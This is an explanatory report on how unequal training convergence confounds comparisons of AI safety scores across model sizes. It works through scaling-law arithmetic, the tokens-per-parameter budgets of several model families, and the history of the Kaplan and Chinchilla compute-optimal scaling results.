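# Unequal convergence as a confound when AI safety results are compared across model sizes

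## What convergence means and how differently models are trained

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce it, come in many sizes. Much research on AI safety relies on cross-scale comparison, in which a small model and a large one take the same test and researchers attribute the difference in score to size. But the models rarely differ only in size. One may have nearly finished learning what the test measures when its developer stopped training it, while the other still had much left to learn. This unequal convergence is a confound, a factor that varies together with the one under study and could itself produce the observed difference.

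Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, put 121 language models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy and combined each model's results into one score out of 100. Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 61.1, and the one with 27 billion scored 70.5. These two models differ in more than size. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the larger model trained on seven times as much text. It also has an image encoder, which the smaller one lacks, and can take in four times as much text at once.

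The widest gap in the breakdown of the score, 58.3 against 33.2, is on tests for hallucination (made-up or unsupported statements), and some of those tests are trivia questions. A model may fail at trivia because it has too few parameters to store the facts, or because it was trained on too little text containing them. The small model scores one point higher on declining harmful requests.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and convergence

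Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and "27B" means 27 billion of them. Developers cut text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and train the model to predict every token from those before it. The training loss measures how badly the predictions go. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of log 4, about 1.39. Perfect prediction would bring it to zero. Training repeatedly shifts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, and developers save copies along the way. These copies, called checkpoints, allow a researcher to test one model at several stages of its training.

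During training, loss drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. It approaches a floor, which is the loss a model of that size would reach with unlimited training data (the next section gives a formula). In this report, a model or tool has converged when further training would barely change the quantity the researcher measures. That quantity is usually a test score rather than the loss, so a model can have converged on one test but not on another.

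Meta's Llama 3 family shows how much convergence can vary with model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes annealing, a last stretch of training in which the developer lowers the size of the adjustments to the model towards zero. It reports that including practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks at this stage raised the 8B model's results by 24.0% on the easier benchmark and 6.4% on the harder one, while the gains for the 405B model were negligible. On these tests the large model had more or less converged and the small one had not, although familiarity with the style of question may account for some of the small model's gain.

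All of this happens within pre-training, the long first stage on general text. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and behave as people prefer. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can stop early too. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes fine-tuning with two passes over more than a million examples, but two passes may not bring a 0.5B model and a 72B model equally close to their final behaviour.

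The number of training tokens per parameter is a rough gauge of how far a model's training has gone. The usual reference point is about 20, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022), which studied how to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. Training at the best split is called compute-optimal. The paper tested its estimate with Chinchilla, a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model is undertrained relative to a stated reference if it has fewer tokens per parameter, and overtrained if it has more.

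Compute-optimal training stops before a large model converges. Hoffmann and colleagues agree with earlier work that such a model should stop short of its lowest possible loss, because past some point the same computation would lower loss more in a larger model. A model trained beyond the compute-optimal point is called "overtrained", but the term doesn't imply a mistake. Meta chose to train its smaller Llama 3 models far beyond that point because a small model with extra training performs better than a compute-optimal model that takes as much computation to run.

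### Probes, monitors and sparse autoencoders

Safety researchers also train their own tools on top of the models. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to detect a property such as deception or harm. Probes are one kind of monitor, which is any trained system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or activations for unsafe behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these features are easier to interpret than the raw numbers.

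Each of these tools has its own parameters and training data, and so its own degree of convergence. The simplest probe has one weight for every number in the activations it takes as input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., OpenAI, 2020) introduced the GPT-3 family, in which such a probe has 768 weights for the smallest model and 12,288 for the largest. If a researcher trains each probe on, say, 500 labelled examples, the probe on the large model has sixteen times as many weights to fit from the same number of examples, and may end up further from its best accuracy. A gap in accuracy between the two probes could then come from a shortage of labels, even if both models represent deception equally clearly.

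### How much training each size receives

OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3 to study how performance depends on size, and gave each 300 billion tokens. In this matched-token comparison, the smallest model received 1,400 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. Later developers mostly stopped giving every size the same number of tokens, but did not settle on a common alternative. The ratios below are the developers' token counts divided by their parameter counts.

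| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 125M | 300B | 2,400 |
| | 1.3B | 300B | 230 |
| | 13B | 300B | 23 |
| | 175B | 300B | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 2T | 2,000 |
| | 4B | 4T | 1,000 |
| | 12B | 12T | 1,000 |
| | 27B | 14T | 520 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 18T dataset | 36,000 if it used the whole dataset once |
| | 72B | 18T dataset | 250 if it used the whole dataset once |
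| Llama 3.2 | 1.23B | up to 9T, after pruning | up to 7,300 |
| | 3.21B | up to 9T, after pruning | up to 2,800 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | about 15T (corpus) | about 1,900 |
| | 70B | about 15T (corpus) | about 210 |
| | 405B | 15.6T | 39 |

Of the Gemma 3 models, the 27B model was trained on the most tokens in total but the fewest per parameter. Which count better reflects convergence depends on how quickly models of each size learn what is being measured, which the table does not show.

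The Qwen2.5 rows assume that each model trained on all 18 trillion tokens, which is the size of the dataset for the whole series. This assumption is risky because the previous generation's models did not all use the same dataset. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the smallest model (0.5B) trained on a 12-trillion-token dataset, while the larger dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) used a higher-quality one of about 7 trillion. The Qwen Team had found no significant improvement from the bigger dataset, so it kept the smaller one for the larger models.

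No such row is possible for the newest of these families. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls its pre-training similar to Gemma 3's, but its section on pre-training gives no token counts. Even the sizes are hard to compare. The smallest model has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of 5 billion in total, one of the larger models uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time, and the 12B model handles images and sound without the separate encoders that the other models use.

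The small Llama models raise a different problem because they did not start from random weights. *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta's announcement, explains that the company made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, removing parts of the finished model in a single step. Meta then restored much of the lost performance through knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. The teachers were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, puts pre-training at up to 9 trillion tokens, excluding the roughly 15 trillion used to train the 8B parent. A 1B model with this history may be much closer to convergence than one trained from random weights, or simply in a different state, even if both have the same number of training tokens per parameter.

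All four Gemma 3 sizes are students as well, and an experiment from that project shows how training length can reverse a conclusion about teacher size. The Gemma Team trained a student under a small teacher and under a large one, for various lengths of time. The small teacher gave better results in short runs, as earlier studies commonly found, but the large teacher gave better results in longer runs. The team suspects that a weaker teacher has a regularising effect (it keeps the student from fitting its data too closely), and that this outweighs the benefit of better guidance in short runs.

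### Why one family is not a size-only series

A natural way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models within one family. Deniz and colleagues do this with Qwen3 and 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, reasoning that the models in each family share an architecture and post-training and "differ only in size". This removes one serious confound, the differences between companies' alignment methods. They conclude that scores rise up to about 4 billion parameters and then level off. Qwen3.5 scores 59.0 at 0.8B, 73.4 at 4B and only 76.3 at 27B. They suggest that models below some minimum size may lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour.

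Gemma 3 fits this account less well once we consider how many tokens each model was trained on. From smallest to largest, the models score 61.1, 65.4, 69.4 and 70.5. The steepest gain per doubling of size comes between 4B and 12B, past the supposed threshold, where the token budget tripled. The curve flattens between 12B and 27B, where the budget grew by only a sixth. Four points on one curve are too few to tell whether the plateau reflects size or training. The 27B model, which had half the tokens per parameter of the 12B, might even have improved more with further training.

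The Llama series mixes three releases: 3.2 at 1B and 3B, 3.1 at 8B, and 3.3 at 70B. Still, the comparison between the 1B and 3B models looks like fairly good evidence for an effect of size. Both have the same parent model, the same teachers and the same upper limit on training tokens, and the 3B model scores 71.8 against the 1B model's 63.9, despite having less training per parameter. The main doubt is that pruning to 1B removes more of the parent, so the 1B model had more lost performance to recover.

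Training alone can change this score more than size does. Deniz and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through further distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its overall score was 50.9, against 72.8 for the ordinary version, and its resistance to adversarially altered inputs fell from 56.9 to 2.6. The overall score therefore dropped 22 points at a fixed size, while scores across the whole Llama range from 1B to 70B span 10 points. This distillation was unusually destructive, and the result is not evidence that Meta's or Google's methods did similar harm. But it does mean that researchers should check, for each family, whether the models differ only in size. A few research suites, including Pythia, come closer to this by training every size on the same text in the same order, but most released families were built as products.

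### Forecasts from small models

Researchers study small models partly because large ones are expensive or don't exist yet. Meta chose Llama 3's mixture of training text by training several small models on each candidate mixture and predicting how a large model would do. Safety forecasts work the same way. Researchers measure some behaviour at three or four sizes and extend the trend to the next model. If differences in training caused part of the trend, the forecast holds only as long as developers keep changing token budgets with size in the same way, and they haven't. Before Chinchilla, developers trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Three years later, a 1B Gemma was trained on 2 trillion.

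Two kinds of trend especially worry safety researchers. One is inverse scaling, where performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. The other is emergence, where performance stays near chance until some scale and then rises abruptly, so developers would get no warning from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases of emergence. The researchers plotted abilities against training computation and against parameters and got curves of similar shape, because the two had grown roughly in proportion in most dense families. They did not plot abilities against the amount of training data, since many families used the same amount at every size. They advised treating emergence as depending on many correlated variables, and said that the models of the time were probably not optimally trained.

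Developers also draw conclusions about small models from evaluations of large ones. The Gemma Team ran a reduced set of safety evaluations on Gemma 3, following the heuristic that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. This becomes unsafe when developers use size as a measure of capability. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*'s benchmarks, the smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with about a tenth of the parameters, so its smaller size would not justify relying on a safety evaluation of the older model.

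## How unequal training produces a false trend

Let y be a score that a researcher measures on models of different sizes, and let c be training progress, the share of a model's possible improvement that its training has already delivered. If c changes from one size to the next, a plot of y against size N mixes two influences. The chain rule from calculus separates them:

dy/dn = ∂y/∂n + (∂y/∂c) · (dc/dn),

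where n is the base-10 logarithm of N, so one step of n is a tenfold increase in size. The left side is the slope that the researcher sees. The first term on the right is the effect of size among models that have made equal progress. The second is the effect of progress on the score, multiplied by the rate at which progress changes with size.

### Four trends from invented numbers

Three hypothetical models have 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. Each scores 50 points, plus 40 times c, plus a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in size.

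| True effect of a tenfold increase | Progress at 100M, 1B, 10B | Scores | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 86, 78, 70 | −8 |
| +8 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 86, 86, 86 | 0 |
| +4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 86, 82, 78 | −4 |
| +4 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 70, 82, 94 | +12 |

In the first row, size has no effect, but scores fall as size increases because the larger models are further from convergence. The same pattern of training hides a real benefit of size in the second row and makes a real benefit look like harm in the third. In the last row, the larger models are closer to convergence than the smaller ones, which makes the benefit of size look three times as large as it is.

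Statisticians call this problem omitted variable bias. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives two conditions for it. The omitted variable must help predict the outcome, and it must correlate with a variable in the analysis. These conditions match the two factors in the second term, and the bias disappears if either factor is zero. The confound therefore does not affect a score that further training would not change, however uneven the token counts are.

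Token counts alone are not enough to determine which model is more converged. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked how well models of different sizes predicted individual tokens during training. A 175B model stopped improving on some tokens after a tenth of its training, while smaller models were still improving on them. A large model can therefore be more converged than a smaller one on easy material but less converged on hard material.

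The confound can also affect a comparison between two designs. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) compares a design called SMT with an ordinary baseline at four sizes, training each model on 164 million tokens. The extra loss from using SMT grew with size, from 1.18 to 1.57, 2.00 and 2.15. Undertraining may explain some of this growth. Compute-optimal training for the 1B model would take about 20 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as it received, and the paper warns that this model was disproportionately undertrained. The paper leaves open whether the extra loss would disappear with enough data.

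### The loss law

When the score is the loss itself, there is a formula for how much training remains. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla study, modelled the loss of a language model with N parameters and D training tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. Their sum is the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the two terms shrink as N and D grow. With unlimited data the data term vanishes, so a model's floor, the lowest loss it can reach at its size, is E + A/N^α.

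The first published constants for this law came from a fit that had not converged, because the fitting program averaged its errors over the runs instead of summing them and so stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of points in a figure. They set aside five runs with extremely few tokens per parameter and fitted the law again. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. They imply that about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal, in line with the original study's other two methods, whereas the first constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the original study's guidance holds up under various changes to the analysis.

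The worked example uses the smallest and largest model sizes in the Pythia suite. *Emergent inabilities* (2023) gives these as 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and reports that all the models were trained on 300 billion tokens. The constants come from DeepMind's models and text, so the results below are illustrative and are not Pythia's actual losses.

| | 70M | 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.901 | 0.150 |
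| Data term | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Reducible loss | 1.033 | 0.283 |
| Data term as a share of reducible loss | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Floor | 2.718 | 1.968 |
| Loss | 2.850 | 2.100 |

Unlimited further text would lower both models' losses by 0.132, which is about an eighth of the small model's reducible loss and nearly half of the large model's. Although both were trained on the same number of tokens, the large model has a much larger share of its possible improvement still ahead of it.

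A plot of raw loss doesn't distort the trend, because the data terms cancel and the gap of 0.750 is exactly the gap between the two floors. The terms don't cancel when reducible loss is plotted on logarithmic axes, as researchers usually do to fit power laws. A line through these two points then gives an exponent of about 0.25 instead of the true 0.35, which understates how much size reduces loss.

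Test scores bring a further distortion. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models and related their average error on 17 tasks to their loss. The error followed

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL),

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. On this curve, a given reduction in loss removes more error when the loss is already low. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, saw the same pattern in a separate set of 47 models. The missing 0.132 would therefore cost the 12B model more accuracy than the 70M model, and a matched-token comparison would understate the large model's advantage at convergence.

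Even for raw loss, the cancellation is only approximate, because the data term isn't quite the same at every model size. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found from a grid of several hundred training runs that larger models gain more from extra text. They propose the form E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, in which the exponent k makes size and data interact. The simpler law without k had errors of up to several percent where model size and token count were most out of balance.

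*Screening Is Enough* (2026) provides independent evidence of this interaction. It introduces Multiscreen, an alternative to the standard Transformer architecture, and trains models of 4M to 4B parameters on the same 275 billion tokens. Over the second half of training, the drop in loss grew steadily with model size, whereas the simple law, if exact, would predict the same drop at every size. The 4B model also strayed slightly from a trend that had been regular up to 1.3B, which the paper attributes partly to incomplete convergence. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, so chance may also have contributed.

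The exact shares, 13% and 47%, are less certain than the conclusion that the larger model has the larger share. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit with the five outliers included gives about 8% and 35%, the original constants give 20% and 59%, and the constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their own runs give roughly 16% and 32%. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of training runs and found that equally good fits can diverge widely outside the data. When such fits were extended to 300 times the computation of the largest run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. But as long as the data term is equal at both sizes, it must be a larger share of the larger model's total, because that total is smaller.

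### Four meanings of equal training

A researcher comparing "equally trained" models has to choose what to make equal. The corrected constants give these results for the same two sizes.

| What is equal | Tokens, 70M | Tokens, 12B | Loss, 70M | Loss, 12B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300B | 300B | 2.850 | 2.100 | 0.750 |
| Tokens per parameter (20) | 1.4B | 240B | 3.659 | 2.111 | 1.548 |
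| Loss | 300B | about 1.7B | 2.850 | 2.850 | 0 |
| Each model at its own floor | unlimited | unlimited | 2.718 | 1.968 | 0.750 |

A matched-token comparison measures the effect of adding parameters when the amount of training text is fixed. In such a comparison, the 70M model is trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on 25.

A matched-ratio comparison shows what happens when a developer scales the model and its data together, as compute-optimal training recommends. At 20 tokens per parameter, the data term is about half of the reducible loss for both models, so they are similarly far along in training. But the larger model has seen 171 times as much text, which accounts for slightly more than half of the gap in loss.

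A matched-loss comparison tests whether two models that predict text equally well still differ in some other way. The 12B model passes the 70M model's final loss after about 1.7 billion tokens, or 0.14 per parameter. That figure is very rough because the scaling law fits badly at so few tokens per parameter. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded all had fewer than 0.4. The 70M model can't match the 12B model's loss of 2.100 however long it trains, because its own loss has a floor of 2.718.

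Comparing models at their floors, meaning the loss each would reach with unlimited training text, shows what size ultimately makes possible. These floors have to be extrapolated, because nobody can train that long. Sardana and colleagues trained a 150M-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling, though more slowly than scaling laws fitted to ordinary training runs predict. None of the curves they fitted matched the long runs at this size well.

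Gadre and colleagues rewrote the law in a way that makes the problem with mixed ratios easy to see. They write M for tokens per parameter and C for training computation, which is roughly 6ND. If α and β are equal, the law becomes

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η) · C^−η,

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. On logarithmic axes, reducible loss against computation forms a straight line for each value of M, and the lines are parallel. Their experiments showed nearly parallel lines for ratios between 20 and 640. The four Gemma 3 models lie on three different lines, because only the 4B and 12B models share a ratio. A slope drawn through the family mixes the effect of computation with the shift from line to line.

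### Why matching on loss removes part of the effect of size

Comparing models only at equal loss leaves out part of the effect of size, even though loss measures what a model has learned more directly than a token count does. Larger models reach lower loss partly because they are larger, and lower loss in turn changes behaviour. Loss is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Holding it equal removes that part of the effect and leaves only what size does in other ways. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls this remainder a controlled direct effect and warns that adjusting for variables that the cause itself influences is "almost always a bad idea" for estimating a full effect.

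Suppose a tenfold increase in model size raises a safety score by 10 points through lower loss and reduces it by 4 points through other effects. The full effect is +6, but a matched-loss comparison shows −4. Someone who took −4 as the full effect of size would conclude that larger models are less safe, when in practice they score higher.

*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with simulated medical data. In the simulation, more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, and also reduces smoking, which causes some cancers. After adjustment for smoking, the apparent increase is 13 points. Smit and colleagues show that adjusting for a mediator can shrink an effect, exaggerate it or reverse its sign, although researchers often assume that adjustment only shrinks the effect.

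The slope formula can't distinguish a mediator from a confound, because both satisfy the two conditions for omitted variable bias. Training progress can be either. It is a confound when a developer gives larger models more text, since that is a separate decision that happens to correlate with size. It is a mediator when every model gets the same text and the largest has the most left to learn because of its size.

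Matching models on loss also creates an imbalance in training tokens, because a large model reaches a small model's loss after seeing less text (1.7 billion tokens against 300 billion in the example above). If the amount of text affects the score in ways that loss doesn't capture, perhaps by exposing the model to more obscure facts, the comparison is confounded even as a measure of the direct effect.

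Some evidence suggests that size does matter at equal loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models of various sizes, including Transformers with 2M to 730M parameters, until the loss converged. Among models with almost the same loss, the larger ones did better on later classification tasks. Individual models also kept improving on those tasks after their loss had stopped falling, so equal loss doesn't guarantee equal convergence on a test. The researchers note that models trained on real large-scale text can't currently get this close to the lowest possible loss, so it's unclear how large the effect is in ordinary language models.

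### When the unmatched trend is the right one

Someone forecasting how the next commercial model will behave may not want to remove differences in training. Developers will train that model in their usual way, and users will see the combined effect of its size and training. Holding tokens or loss fixed would produce a forecast for a model that nobody plans to release, so the relevant quantity is the whole slope, including the part due to differences in training.

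Like any forecast from small models, this forecast holds only while training practice stays the same. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how that practice changed after early 2023, when the cost of serving millions of users gave developers a reason to use growing budgets to train smaller models on more text instead of building bigger ones. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's 70B models, noting that Llama 3 used more training computation than Llama 2 at the same size. Sardana and colleagues report that the training text grew from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. A trend based on size alone would predict no difference between those two models. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by estimating the effects of size and training separately and combining them based on how developers are likely to train the next model.

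### Undertrained models and models that could never catch up

When a small model does worse than a large one, more training may or may not be able to close the gap. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by comparing the small model's loss floor with the loss a large model reaches under compute-optimal training. If the floor is lower, the small model is undertrained and could catch up with more data. If it is higher, matching the large model requires more parameters.

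Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a 12B model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have a loss of 2.111. A 3B model could match that loss after about 4 trillion tokens, but a model with fewer than about 1.8 billion parameters could not match it with any amount of data. Huang and colleagues quote higher exponents for Chinchilla, 0.46 and 0.51, but their definitions work with any constants.

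It is harder to establish whether such a boundary exists in practice. Sardana and colleagues considered an earlier proposal that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never catch up, and found no evidence for it, because loss never levelled off in their experiments. This doesn't rule out a floor, since a loss that follows the scaling law keeps falling towards its floor without reaching it.

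Huang and colleagues first tested the idea on small artificial networks trained on 32 tasks at once. Some tasks appeared much more often than others, and each consisted of many features of varying importance. Their analysis predicts that a network with room for N features will keep the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within that task. As predicted, narrow networks failed on the rarer tasks. Training up to ten times longer did not lower the loss, so undertraining doesn't explain the failures.

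The cause seems to be competition between tasks. The researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then presented it in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task, then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so they retained what they had learned of the rare task until it appeared again.

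They then trained language models of 4M to 4B parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with two artificial tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and showed less interference from the ordinary text.

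These runs are weaker evidence that the small models could never catch up. The runs were finite, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not study overtrained language models, where a small model would have its best chance of catching up. The claim about unlimited data therefore rests mainly on the artificial networks and the loss law. The small networks could in principle learn each task, but failed because of what else was in the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more common in the data may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger, so a model's floor on a particular skill depends on its training mixture as well as its size.

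## The first scaling laws as a documented case

Unequal training distorted at least one influential result about model size, and researchers have since traced the causes in detail. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how loss falls as parameters, training text and computation increase, and estimated how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a different split in the Chinchilla study.

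### Two answers to one question

Both studies described the best model size and the best number of training tokens as powers of the training computation C.

| | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size grows as | C^0.73 | C^0.50 |
| Best number of tokens grows as | C^0.27 | C^0.50 |
| With 10 times the computation | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens | 3.2 times each |
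| With 1,000 times the computation | 155 times the parameters, 6.5 times the tokens | 32 times each |

The 0.50 comes from the first of three methods in the Chinchilla study. The other two gave 0.49 and 0.46 for model size.

The 2020 advice was to spend most of any new computation on a bigger model and to stop training when the loss was still about 10% above its converged value. The largest models of the next two years followed this pattern, growing from 175 billion parameters to 530 billion with little change in the amount of training text.

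Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation, but it had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%, both without worked examples in the prompt. The text that the two models wrote unprompted was about equally toxic.

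Anyone who compared these two models by size alone would conclude that larger models are less truthful. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the split between parameters and text, because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the algorithm that computes each update to the parameters) and a slightly different mixture of text. In a smaller experiment that isolated this effect better, two models were each trained with 10^21 arithmetic operations. The 2.8B model, sized according to the new law, ended with a lower loss than the 4.7B model, sized according to the old one.

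Developers now routinely train small models on more data than either law recommends, so both laws are outdated as practical advice. The reason the laws disagreed still matters to anyone who compares models of different sizes.

### Why a checkpoint is not a finished short run

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers change it during a run according to a schedule. It usually starts near zero and climbs to a peak during a warmup, because large steps at the very beginning can destabilise training. Then it decays, often along a cosine curve:

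rate = peak × ½ · (1 + cos(πt/T)),

where t is the number of tokens so far and T is the planned length of the schedule. While the rate is high, the model learns quickly but its steps keep overshooting, which holds the loss above what the model could reach. As the steps shrink, the parameters settle and the loss drops further.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what loss a model reaches after 13 billion tokens. They could train it on a schedule that ends at 13 billion, or avoid a separate run by saving a checkpoint at that point from a run planned for 131 billion. Both models have seen the same amount of text, but the checkpoint is only a tenth of the way through its schedule, and by the formula its learning rate is just 2.4% below the peak. It has missed most of the learning-rate decay that the short run completed, so its loss is higher than a finished model's would be.

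Hoffmann and colleagues measured the effect of an overlong learning-rate schedule by training with cosine schedules one to five times as long as the run. Performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

Developers can avoid choosing the training length in advance. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) kept the learning rate constant after warmup and lowered it to zero over a short final cooldown. A cooldown lasting less than 20% of the steps matched the final loss of a well-tuned cosine schedule. Developers can therefore start cooldowns from several checkpoints of one long run and get a finished model at each length.

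### The first diagnosis

Kaplan and colleagues trained almost all their models on the same schedule of 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens, with a 3,000-step warmup and a cosine decay to zero. For smaller budgets, they took the loss from partway through these runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that such losses are too high, which makes short training look less effective than it is. In their view, this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than training text. They also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the best model size does not follow a perfectly straight trend as computation grows.

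In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues tried several learning rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and called the choice "mostly irrelevant", provided that the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. That finding concerned the end of training, but the disputed losses were measured partway through. They also listed as a caveat that short runs might benefit from higher learning rates, which they had not tried.

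The diagnosis was plausible, and the experiment on schedule length showed that a mismatched decay raises loss, but it did not show that fixing the decay would change the exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the 2020 result to "*early*, non-converged training dynamics".

### Testing the diagnosis

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old law and then corrected its suspected faults one by one. They used more than 900 training runs, covering 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two web-text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

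Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to the published 0.73 by estimating what would have happened with smaller batches (a batch is the text that a model processes between updates). Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88.

| Experiment | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
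| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction is to count the computation in a language model's last layer, which turns the model's internal activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their estimates. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but it excluded about 90% of the computation in the smallest ones.

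The learning-rate warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every model size. A model with 5 million parameters reaches 20 tokens per parameter after about 100 million tokens, when its learning rate would still be below 7% of the peak. Small models therefore needed extra text to get through the warmup, which inflated the best number of tokens at small budgets. As a result, the best number of tokens seemed to grow slowly with computation, while the best model size seemed to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

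Matching the learning rate decay to each run, as the first diagnosis implied, lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The last experiment then reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so the Chinchilla result does not require decay. Matching the decay probably had little effect because the old schedule was so long that decay had barely begun at any of these budgets. The best runs used at most 10 billion tokens, by which point the rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. All the models therefore lacked decay to a similar degree, and adding it lowered their losses without much changing which size was best.

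The final correction tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size. The earlier experiments had used a batch of about half a million tokens for every model size, which would give the 5M model only about 200 updates over its 100 million training tokens. The tuned batch for that model is one-thirteenth as large, and the tuned learning rate is about four times as high. The original values were already close to suitable for models with a few hundred million parameters.

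Counting the last layer accounted for about two-fifths of the total fall in the exponent on RefinedWeb. Warmup and tuning contributed roughly three-tenths each, if tuning is compared with the earlier experiment that also had no decay. These shares might differ if the corrections were made in another order.

Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right. Learning-rate decay does lower loss, and Porian and colleagues found that the benefit grows with compute. A learning-rate schedule also includes warmup, so a generous reading of the original explanation covers one of the real causes. Porian and colleagues thought that reading less likely, because the supporting experiment had varied only the decay and later papers took the claim to be about decay.

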